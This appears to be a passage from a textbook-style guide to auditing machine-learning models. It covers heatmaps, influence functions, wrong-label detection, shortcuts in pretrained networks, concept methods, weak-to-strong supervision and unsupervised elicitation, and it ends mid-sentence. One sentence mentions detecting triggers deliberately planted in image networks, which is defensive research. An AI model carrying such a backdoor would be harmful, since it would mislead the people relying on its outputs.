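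A network might diagnose cancer from the colour of the stain while its attention falls on the tumour. A pathologist would then approve of a heatmap that doesn't show what drove the diagnosis. A network that predicts TP53 mutations may respond to subtle features that pathologists don't normally use, so its heatmap could look odd and still be faithful. On CAMELYON16, a reviewer who judged TransMIL by its attention map would probably distrust it, although it was one of the most accurate classifiers in the comparison.

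A pathologist's approval of a heatmap also means little without a baseline. Afonso and colleagues' breast-cancer slides were at least 90% tumour, so if a heatmap highlighted ten patches at random on one of them, about nine would contain tumour. A pathologist could then reasonably conclude that the network was relying on tumour tissue, even though the patches were random.

For a fairer review, the auditor could show the pathologist pairs of heatmaps for the same slides, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights, and ask which looks more sensible without revealing which is which. If she prefers the trained network's map in 11 of 20 pairs, her choices are no better than chance. If she prefers it in 18, the trained network's maps contain something that the random network's maps lack, but they still may not show what the output depends on.

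Even a good heatmap doesn't replace an audit sample. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts who rated reliable reference labels, performance and generalisability as essential for AI tests in cancer care, but rated explainability only as recommended.

Pathologists are most useful here when they object to something specific in the heatmap, such as bright patches on a pen mark, a tissue fold or the edge of the glass. The auditor couldn't have found these from an accuracy figure, but can now delete them from every slide where they occur and count how many diagnoses change. If 40 of 200 change, the network was using something that isn't disease. If none do, the heatmap was probably misleading, although the network may have had other evidence for the same diagnoses.

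## Tracing errors to labelling rules, training examples and shortcuts

If deleting a pen mark from an image changes the network's diagnosis, the network was using the mark, but the auditor still doesn't know why. The cause might be a labelling rule, some wrongly labelled training examples, or pretraining that made the network respond to writing before it was trained on diagnoses. These causes need different fixes, so an auditor who has confirmed an error should trace it to its source.

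### How one training example affects an output

The most reliable way to measure the effect of a training example is to leave it out, train again and compare the outputs. Doing this for each of the property company's 100,000 reports would take 100,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect using the network that has already been trained.

Suppose training gave example $z_i$ slightly more weight. The network's weights would shift a little, and so would its loss $\ell$ on the output under investigation, $z'$. The influence of the example is the rate of that change:

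$$\phi_i(z') = -\nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i)$$

Here $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. An example with positive influence pushes the network towards the error. Removing one of $N$ examples should change the loss by about $-\phi_i/N$.

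Suppose a model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, which it gives as its answer for every report. The loss is $\tfrac12(y-\theta)^2$, and 25 of the 100 training labels are 1 while the rest are 0, so training gives $\theta = 0.25$. The gradient is 0.25 for a report whose correct answer is 0 and −0.75 for a training example labelled 1, and $H$ is 1. The influence is therefore 0.1875, and removing that example should lower the loss on that report by 0.001875. Retraining without the example lowers it by 0.001865. With only four training examples, one of them labelled 1, the estimated reduction would be 0.047 and the actual reduction 0.031. The formula is a linear approximation around the trained weights, so it works best when the example is a small part of the training data.

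Deep networks need further approximations. The Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries, which is too many to store. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* avoids building it. To find $H^{-1}v$ for a gradient $v$, a program starts with $h = v$ and repeats

$$h \leftarrow v + (I - H_b)\,h$$

where $H_b$ is the Hessian for a small random batch of examples. Once $h$ settles down, $Hh$ is approximately $v$, so $h$ is the answer. The program repeats this several times and averages the results.

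The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Deep networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, and no similar trick fixes the problem. Most of the experiments therefore used logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, on features from pretrained networks. Even then, influence scores tend to be better for ranking examples than for predicting the size of an effect.

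### Splitting the effect among rules and votes

In a network trained on rules, a wrong training label may come from one bad vote among several good ones. The source-aware method calculates a separate influence for each vote. If the label model takes a simple vote share, and $m_i$ rules voted on report $i$, the loss for that report is already a sum with one term per vote:

$$\ell_i = -\sum_j \frac{1}{m_i}\,\log f(x_i)_{\lambda_{ij}}$$

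Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the vote of rule $j$, and $f(x_i)_{\lambda_{ij}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the class the rule voted for. Each term has its own gradient and therefore its own influence. Adding up the influences of a rule's terms gives the rule's influence, and adding up those of a report's terms gives the report's ordinary influence. Label models such as Snorkel's don't combine votes by addition, so the researchers first fit an additive approximation to the label model's probabilities.

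Suppose ten reports in the company's archive mention smoke. Three describe real faults and seven describe stains. All three rules vote on all ten reports, and the prompt rule is right every time. A very simple network learns a single probability $p$ that any report mentioning smoke describes a fault. Since 18 of the 30 votes are for "fault", it learns $p = 0.6$ and wrongly flags a new report about a stain.

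If the network's adjustable number is the log-odds of $p$, the gradient of the loss on the new report is $p$, the Hessian is $p(1-p)$, and the gradient for one "fault" vote is $-(1-p)/3$. The influence of that vote is

$$-\,p \times \frac{1}{p(1-p)} \times \left(-\frac{1-p}{3}\right) = \frac13$$

The same calculation gives −1/2 for a "no fault" vote.

| Rule | "Fault" votes | "No fault" votes | Influence on the error |
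|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 10 | 0 | +3.33 |
| Priority code | 5 | 5 | −0.83 |
| Language-model prompt | 3 | 7 | −2.50 |

Only the keyword rule pushes the network towards the error. Removing it should lower the loss by 3.33/10, or 0.33. Retraining on the other two rules' votes lowers the loss by 0.41, and $p$ falls to 40%, so the network no longer flags the stain.

Ordinary influence could have hidden this. On some of the stain reports, only the keyword rule voted "fault". The influence scores of the three votes on such a report add up to $1/3 - 1/2 - 1/2 = -0.67$, so the report as a whole appears helpful even though one of its votes is wrong.

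### What the source-aware experiments found

The researchers tested the method on 13 datasets of tables, text and images. In one image task, each rule was a classifier trained on a different style of picture, and the final classifier misclassified a photograph of a dog as a golf club. With two of the three label models, the most influential training image was the same picture of a dog, which the label model had mislabelled as a golf club. But the most influential rule was the classifier trained on paintings with one label model and the classifier trained on clip art with the other, so an engineer who looked only at the training image could not have distinguished the two cases.

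They also ranked individual votes by their influence on a set of expert-labelled examples, to see whether the wrong votes came first. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With majority-vote labels, the method averaged 0.84, or 0.88 in a version that also allows for each vote's effect on its own loss. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from the same expert labels scored 0.64. With the other two label models, the method's best versions scored 0.70 and 0.76. Two further baselines, based on votes that contradicted the label model or the final classifier, seem too weak to be informative, since with one label model they had identical scores on all 13 datasets.

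With majority-vote labels, discarding the harmful votes and retraining lowered the average test loss from 0.78 to 0.51, while discarding whole examples lowered it only to 0.66. A two-layer neural network gave broadly similar results, although discarding votes was only slightly better than discarding examples for two of the three label models. The researchers did not test deeper networks.

This kind of general clean-up needs many correct labels, whereas tracing one known error needs only one. The expert-labelled sets held between 97 and 5,561 examples. If the company used its audit sample for this, it would need new readings to measure the repaired network.

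The estimates for whole rules are less dependable. When the researchers removed each rule in turn and retrained, the true ranking of the rules had an average correlation of 0.68 to 0.77 with the estimated ranking, depending on the label model. On film reviews with majority-vote labels, the correlation was −0.7. That dataset has only five rules, so one or two misplaced rules can change the correlation a lot, but retraining without each rule is also easy. The property company should do this for its three rules and use influence functions only for its 187,300 individual votes.

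### Finding wrong labels in a finished network

A hospital that takes over a trained network and its training labels may want to find the wrong labels before it has seen the network make any errors. Looking for training examples that the network misclassifies works early in training, but the network later learns to reproduce the wrong labels too, so their losses and gradients become small.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a preliminary version dated November 2026, use the direction of the gradient instead of its size. Let $g_i(y)$ be the gradient for example $i$ under label $y$, taken over certain weights in the last four blocks of the network. Dividing its absolute values by their sum gives what they call the gradient allocation:

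$$q_i(y) = \frac{|g_i(y)|}{\lVert g_i(y)\rVert_1}$$

Gradients of (0.002, −0.006, 0.002) and (2, −6, 2) both give an allocation of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), so it doesn't matter that fitting a label has shrunk its gradient.

The allocation reflects both the input and the label, because a layer's gradient is the product of the activity produced by the input and the error signal produced by the label. An image of a cat labelled "dog" combines a cat's activity with a dog's error signal, so its allocation is typical of neither. Changing the label to "cat" makes the allocation typical of a cat.

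To detect this, the method computes the mean allocation $\mu_c$ of the examples labelled $c$ and measures how much better an example fits its own class than any other:

$$m_i(y) = \cos(q_i(y), \mu_y) - \max_{c \ne y} \cos(q_i(y), \mu_c)$$

It then relabels the example as the closest other class $a$, recalculates the allocation, and flags the original label $y_i$ if $m_i(a) > m_i(y_i)$. If the cat's margin were −0.05 as a dog and 0.20 as a cat, the method would flag the label and propose "cat". It needs no expert labels or further training.

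The main test used CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues trained two types of image network until each reproduced 99% to 100% of the wrong labels. The method distinguished wrong labels from right ones with an AUC between 0.94 and 0.96, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss, the size of the gradient and an example's influence on itself.

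The method did less well on some other label sets. These results are for one of the two networks after training had finished:

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Flagged labels | Flags that were correct | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3% | 19.4% | 99% | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest human labels | 39.4% | 28.9% | 97% | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels | 41.3% | 19.2% | 96% | 0.912 |
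| CIFAR-10H, one annotator per image | 5.2% | 1.4% | 89% | 0.900 |
| Food photographs, web-search labels | 19.2% | 13.1% | 74% | 0.876 |

The share of labels that the method flags equals the true share of wrong labels times the method's recall, divided by its precision. This share understates the error rate here because the wrong labels the method misses outnumber the correct labels it flags. Early in training, it can instead overstate the error rate. After the network had made two passes through a set of food photographs with 40% wrong labels, the method flagged 53% of the labels, including many correct ones that the network had not yet learned.

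The method did much worse on text, with an average AUC of 0.72 over nine settings with three language models. Once a model had fitted its wrong labels, the method usually flagged between 1% and 12% of the labels, although nearly 40% were wrong. The property company's network processes text, so a low count of flags would be weak evidence that its labels are correct.

Li and colleagues also didn't test labels from written rules. If a keyword rule marks every smoke stain as a fault, smoke stains become part of the average "fault" allocation, which could hide the error. The labels from web searches are probably the closest comparison, and they had the lowest AUC in the table. However, the method worked well on CIFAR-10, with an AUC of 0.99, when the wrong labels always named one particular similar class, such as "automobile" for a truck.

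Confident learning is a good alternative for a company that can do more training. It trains several networks on different parts of the data and checks each label against a network that was not trained on it. Over 11 image settings, confident learning had an average AUC of 0.969, against 0.958 for the gradient method. It came closer to the true error rate, but only 85% of its flags were correct, compared with 94% for the gradient method. It took about 23 minutes of computing, while the gradient method took 14 seconds to check 5,000 images.

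The gradient method also lets a hospital use an outside auditor without sharing its images. The hospital can do the gradient calculations itself and send the auditor 24 numbers per image for a ten-class task, plus a few totals for each class. Li and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct images from these numbers. Among 1,000 candidate images, the correct one was the closest match to the reconstruction only 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected by chance.

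### Shortcuts learned without task labels

Many projects train a small classifier on top of a network that someone else pretrained without task labels. Correcting the labels may not remove an error that the network learned during pretraining. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in such networks. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

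They examined four image networks. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version of it adapted to medical images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to recognise two altered crops of a picture as the same picture. All four turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\Phi_k(x)$ and measure the similarity of two images by multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. To find what makes two images similar, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method called BiLRP:

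$$\text{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x'))$$

Relevance propagation (LRP) traces each number back to regions of its image, and the product $\otimes$ gives a score to every pair of regions, one from each image. If a printed label in one X-ray has a relevance of 3 for a number and a printed label in another has a relevance of 2 for the same number, the pair adds 6 to the similarity. The method needs neither task labels nor information about where the images came from.

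In the medical test, a classifier built on PubMedCLIP had to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive images came from one collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the GitHub images alone, where it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative cases (40%). With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 59%, but even 23% would be a problem. BiLRP showed that pairs of positive X-rays were similar largely because both had writing on them.

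Kauffmann and colleagues found other shortcuts in ordinary photographs. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins all responded to the people in pictures of fish and hardly at all to the fish.

They also studied anomaly detectors, which learn what a normal product looks like and flag anything different. A simple detector called D2Neighbors compares a product's pixels with those of flawless examples. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 on five kinds of product. But a version of relevance propagation that separates coarse patterns from fine detail showed that part of its anomaly score came from fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths the pictures, which arguably improves them, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

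| Model and task | What changed | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo added to every photograph | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | Only photographs with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | – |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | Only photographs with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | – |
| D2Neighbors, defects (F1) | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
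| PatchCore, defects (F1) | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The researchers repaired CLIP by removing the filters in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. For D2Neighbors and PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, they blurred every image before the detector received it. Their main results don't include a repaired model for the X-rays or the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from how the networks learn. Text in a picture often helps to match it with a caption, and a person in the middle of a picture makes two crops of it easy to match. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures than SimCLR and Barlow Twins, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the learning method. Either way, the company that trains the final classifier may not control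 the pretraining, and every classifier built on the same network can inherit its shortcuts.

### Asking about named concepts

A heatmap can show that a network used a region of tissue but not what it responded to there. Concept methods measure how much the network uses a named feature, such as "enlarged nuclei". Older versions needed experts to label examples of each concept. Newer ones use a model trained to match images with text, so an auditor can describe the concept in words instead.

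Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, built a slide classifier this way. An attention network picks 20 patches from the slide. A pathology model called CONCH then measures how well each patch $j$ matches a phrase for each concept $c$, which gives a score $f_{jc}$. The contribution of a concept to the diagnosis is

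$$\kappa_c = w_c\,\beta_c \sum_{j=1}^{20} f_{jc}$$

where $w_c$ is a learned coefficient and $\beta_c$ an attention weight for the concept. The contributions and a constant add up to the tumour score, which a standard function turns into a probability. If "necrotic areas" contributes 2 to a score of 1.5, taking that term away leaves −0.5, and the probability of a tumour falls from 82% to 38%. A pathologist can then look for dead tissue in the 20 patches. As with patch contributions, removing it from the slide might have a different effect.

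The concepts describe only part of the model. They don't explain its choice of patches, which strongly affects performance. On the lymph-node dataset CAMELYON16, the model had an AUC of 0.916, but when Sun and colleagues trained the concept part alone, without the attention network to choose patches, the AUC was 0.688. A model using image features without concepts did better than either, at 0.970.

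A concept's name can also be wrong. CONCH gave patches of fat cells a high score for "fibrous tissue", so a diagnosis attributed to fibrous tissue might have been based on fat. Sun and colleagues had a pathologist look at five high-scoring patches for each concept and dropped the concepts that didn't match. This is a sensible precaution, but a concept that matches only 80% of its high-scoring patches would still pass all five checks about a third of the time.

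The researchers then asked three pathologists to choose the five most important concepts for each of ten slides per dataset. On CAMELYON16, the model's top five shared 38%, 55% and 53% of their concepts with the three pathologists' choices. Five concepts chosen at random from the list of 13 would share 38% on average. On the prostate dataset, agreement averaged 36%, the same as for random choices from its list of 14. Sun and colleagues present these results as evidence that the model's concepts align with the pathologists', but the prostate result doesn't support this. The pathologists' choices are also an uncertain standard, because they agreed with each other only 48% to 65% of the time.

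Sun's method requires a new classifier. Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, developed TextCAVs, a method for questioning an existing one. A concept activation vector is a direction in a network's internal activations that stands for a concept. TextCAVs starts from a phrase, passes it through a CLIP model, and uses a learned linear map to turn the result into a direction $v_c$ in the network under audit. The network's sensitivity to the concept is

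$$S_{c,k} = v_c \cdot \nabla_{\!h}\, z_k$$

where $z_k$ is the score for class $k$ and $h$ the activations. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards the concept raises the score. An auditor of a chest X-ray network could therefore ask about "pacemaker" without collecting any pictures of pacemakers. Nicolson used the method to debug a chest X-ray classifier and to detect triggers that someone had deliberately planted in image networks.

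Nicolson also describes three ways in which concept vectors can mislead. The vectors for one concept may have different effects in different layers, so a result from one layer may not hold in the next. Concepts can also become entangled. In artificial pictures where red shapes were increasingly likely to be triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" grew more alike. Finally, a vector may depend on where the concept appears in the image. He recommends making vectors for several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected relationship, and plotting where in the image each vector is strongest. Entanglement matters most when looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut is a feature that tends to occur with the real evidence. If "pacemaker" and "heart disease" are entangled, a high sensitivity to one might reflect the other.

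### Changing the suspected feature

Influence scores, relevance maps and concept scores can identify a likely shortcut. To confirm it, the auditor changes the suspected feature, keeps everything else the same, and measures the output again.

In the logo test, for example, CLIP's accuracy fell by 4.5 points when every photograph had the logo, which then no longer helped to distinguish garbage trucks from fire engines. The logo also covers part of the picture, but this can't explain much of the drop, because the same logo lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only 0.3 points and didn't lower Barlow Twins' at all. The fish test is less conclusive because it used different photographs instead of edited versions of the originals. A network trained with ordinary labels also lost 2 points, perhaps because the remaining photographs were harder.

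The property company can run a similar test on "new tenant". It takes 500 unflagged reports and adds "before new tenant moves in" to each. Those words don't affect whether a defect could injure someone, so no report should gain a flag. Suppose 60 do. Adding any text might change some flags, so the company also adds "before end of month" to the original 500. If 5 reports gain a flag this time, the mention of a new tenant accounts for a net increase of about 55 flags, or 11% of the reports.

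The company should also delete the phrase from flagged reports that contain it. If 80 of 200 reports lose their flags, those 80 flags depended on the phrase. If no flag changes, other words in the reports, such as a moving date, may be enough to keep the flags in place.

These edits show that the network uses the phrase, but they don't show where it learned to do so. If the company suspects the dispatcher's urgent codes, it can retrain without the priority rule and repeat the test. If the 11% falls to almost nothing, the rule was the source. Otherwise, the company should look at the other rules and the pretrained language model. Training runs differ by chance, so it should train each version several times, including a control with the same number of votes removed at random. Li and colleagues used this kind of control when they removed examples flagged as wrongly labelled. Removing the flagged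 examples raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points across 22 image settings, while removing the same number of random examples changed it by less than two points in every setting.

The auditor should test a repair in the same way and also measure accuracy on unedited inputs, in case the repair removed something useful. Without its text filters, CLIP was still 85.2% accurate on the original truck photographs. Removing them would probably reduce accuracy on a task that involved reading road signs.

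## Judging a model that knows more than its supervisors

An audit sample works because an expert can recognise a right answer, but a model may become better at a task than the people who supervise it. Suppose the property company trains a language model to name the cause of boiler faults, using its technicians' guesses as labels, and those guesses are right 60% of the time. The model may already know more about boilers than the technicians do, because its pretraining data included manuals and textbooks. When it disagrees with a technician, nobody at the company can tell whether the model is right.

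### Disagreement that could be error or improvement

As with labelling rules, agreement with the technicians' labels doesn't determine the model's accuracy. If the cause is always either a faulty pump or a faulty valve, and the model disagrees with the technicians on 30% of boilers, its accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on how often it is right when they disagree.

Asking the technicians to look again will catch careless mistakes, but not mistakes that come from something they never learned. Their agreement with the model isn't reliable evidence either, because both could be wrong about the same boilers. They could share errors on 10% of the boilers or on 40%, depending on how many of the technicians' mistakes the model corrected.

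Taking a boiler apart would settle one case, but many questions have no such test. Researchers therefore study the problem on tasks with known answers, which they hide during training.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment in which a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a strong pretrained model on those labels, including the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the main finding that a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. This is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it learned from.

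To measure the effect, researchers train another copy of the strong model on correct labels and treat its accuracy as a ceiling. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{accuracy of supervisor}}{\text{accuracy of strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{accuracy of supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the model trained on weak labels 80% and the fully supervised model 90%, the score is $(80-60)/(90-60)$, or two thirds. A model that copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score.

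Measuring all three accuracies requires correct labels, and so does training the ceiling model. The boiler company has none, so it can't calculate how much of the gap its own model has recovered. It could try the calculation on old cases whose causes were found later, using the guesses that the technicians made at the time. The result would apply to today's cases only if they resemble the old ones, and faults that somebody eventually explained may be easier to diagnose than those still unexplained.

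The share of the gap recovered is also unstable when the gap is small. With 400 test examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 points. An error of that size changes the share by about 7 percentage points when supervisor and ceiling are 30 points apart, and by 40 when they are 5 points apart. A model that has recovered two thirds of the gap in the example is still wrong in one case in five.

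### When the strong model improves on its labels

A strong model can beat its supervisor by drawing on what it learned in pretraining. If it already has a usable notion of, say, a harmful reply, even unreliable labels can point to that notion. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with copies of two language models saved at different stages of pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained a simple classifier on top of each copy to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless, using labels from a smaller model. The first 15 or so copies of Pythia did not beat their supervisor. Later copies did, and then their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated.

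Yao and colleagues also found that they could predict the effect from how accurately a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could detect the concept. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation. The student in this experiment was itself a simple classifier on the same activations, which makes the result less surprising. An auditor would still need correct labels to measure the probe's accuracy.

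Better pretraining doesn't remove the supervisor's influence. In a simplified mathematical model, Yao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the student's remaining error that includes the term $2\varphi^2/\mu^2$. Here $\varphi$ bounds how far the weak labels push training off course, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the true pattern pulls it back. Doubling the supervisor's bias quadruples this term.

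Training for too long can also undo the gain. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that Burns and colleagues had to stop training early to keep the strong model from overfitting to its weak teacher. Yao and colleagues saw the same in simulations, where the student's error fell below the supervisor's and then rose back towards it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large experiments in which adding teacher-labelled examples also eventually eliminated the gain. An engineer who has only the weak labels can't easily tell when to stop, because agreement with them may keep rising while accuracy falls.

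A student that is already better than its teacher can lose ground from the start. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a language model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to imitate a smaller one that scored 51.3%. The larger model's score fell to about 50%. They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the smaller model:

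$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the small model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, before or after that training. If training doubled an answer's probability, $\Delta$ is $\log 2$, however likely the answer was before. The larger model rose to 63.1% with this signal as its reward. However, the small model had learned from problems whose answers a program could check, so the method still depended on having correct answers.

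*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still generally perform worse than those trained on correct labels. It also warns that confident wrong labels can ruin training when the new data differ from the old.

### Weak supervisors that rely on shortcuts

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors that had learned a shortcut. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, 95% of the training pictures show a bird against the background typical of its kind, so a supervisor trained on them may judge the bird by its background.

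Liu and colleagues derive formulas for the error of supervisor and student in a simplified regression problem. When the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and there are plenty of unlabelled examples, the errors are proportional to

$$\text{supervisor: } p + M(t-\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + M(u-\ell)^2$$

The minority's share is $\ell$ in the supervisor's training data, $u$ in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and $t$ in the test data. $M$ grows as the supervisor's features separate the two groups more sharply, and $p \ge 2$ is the number of dimensions those features need to describe the groups.

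If $u = \ell$, the student's error is 1, which is always lower than its supervisor's. But if $\ell = 0.4$, $t = 0.5$, $p = 2$, $M = 20$ and the minority makes up only 10% of the unlabelled data, the student's error is 2.8, higher than the supervisor's 2.2, and more unlabelled data of the same kind won't help.

Tests with five pretrained image models and four datasets broadly agreed with the theory. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, students outperformed it on all four datasets if the unlabelled data were equally unbalanced. Balancing the unlabelled data made the gain smaller, though an engineer who knew about the background problem would probably have done so as a precaution. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a biased supervisor makes many of its mistakes on minority pictures, so adding more of them produces more wrong labels.

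Liu and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority. After the usual training, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train on those again with the loss

$$L = \frac{1 - P^q}{q}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label, and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. The ordinary logarithmic loss on a label to which the student gives a probability of 1% is 4.6, but with $q = 1$ this loss is only 0.99, so a confident student is under less pressure to adopt a label it contradicts. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The remedy relies on the student's confidence being informative, and the researchers could confirm that it worked only because they had the correct labels.

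### A probe for statements and their negations

Another approach, unsupervised elicitation, tries to get a model to report what it knows without any labels for the task. One of the best-known methods, contrast-consistent search (2022), trains a truth probe, which is intended to separate true statements from false ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain how the method works in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

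The auditor writes each claim twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and records the model's activations at the last word of each version. She subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no". Without this step, the probe could simply detect which word came last. She then trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, by minimising

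$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near 0, so it penalizes answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method finds two opposite groups of statements without identifying which group is true. Canavan and colleagues followed the original work and chose the direction that scored better against the correct answers. This slightly favours the unsupervised probes, because a probe with an AUC of 0.3 becomes one with 0.7. An auditor without labels would need a few statements she is sure are true to choose the direction.

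A more serious weakness is that properties other than truth also reverse between a statement and its negation. If a prompt mentions that a professor believes the claim, whether the professor would agree also separates the claim from its negation perfectly, and the loss has no term that distinguishes truth from the professor's opinion.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$, the score is

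$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D)$$

where $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the model predicts each of four labels from the other three with a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If it can only guess, with a probability of 0.5 each, the sum is −2.77. The contradictions can be simple ones, such as calling reply A better than reply B and also B better than A. They matter because giving every example the same label can make the labels very easy to predict.

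Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method starts by labeling about eight examples at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score. It may also keep one that lowers the score, with a probability that shrinks over time, so that the search can recover from early mistakes. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

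The table shows accuracy after training on labels from different sources, except for the last column, which shows the accuracy of a contrast-consistent probe. Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the probe's best layer and direction.

| Task | Reference labels | Coherence method | GPT-4o's labels | Contrast-consistent probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
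| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each is a single judgement by a human annotator. The results were so close to those from training on correct labels that the team suspected the labels had leaked. They repeated the experiment with the labels deleted from the files, and one team member reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

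The blog task comes closest to the boiler company's situation. Five human annotators reached only 60% accuracy on 100 test examples, while the method reached about 80%. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so researchers can be sure that the model was more accurate than the annotators. A company whose model outperformed its staff would have no such record to check the model against.

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but asked a 70-billion-parameter model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing. It can bring out a concept that the model already associates with the question, but it can't discover what the person asking has in mind. If the company uses its insurance policy's definition of a "dangerous" fault, the method's labels may be coherent but describe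 some other kind of danger.

In a larger test, the team used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained on the company's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and coding. But another of the company's models gave those scores, so they aren't independent evidence that the assistant's answers were right.

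### Stress tests of February 2026

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks make these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth tends to be the most prominent difference between examples, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. Real tasks may lack all three features, so the researchers built datasets that each lack one.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 language models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters and no training as assistants. The methods included plain prompting, contrast-consistent search, and a probe along the direction in which activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of each example differ most. Another method was "bootstrapped" prompting, in which the model labels examples that then serve as demonstrations in the next round. Another probe was trained on easy number comparisons, in the hope that what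 it learned about truth would carry over to harder tasks.

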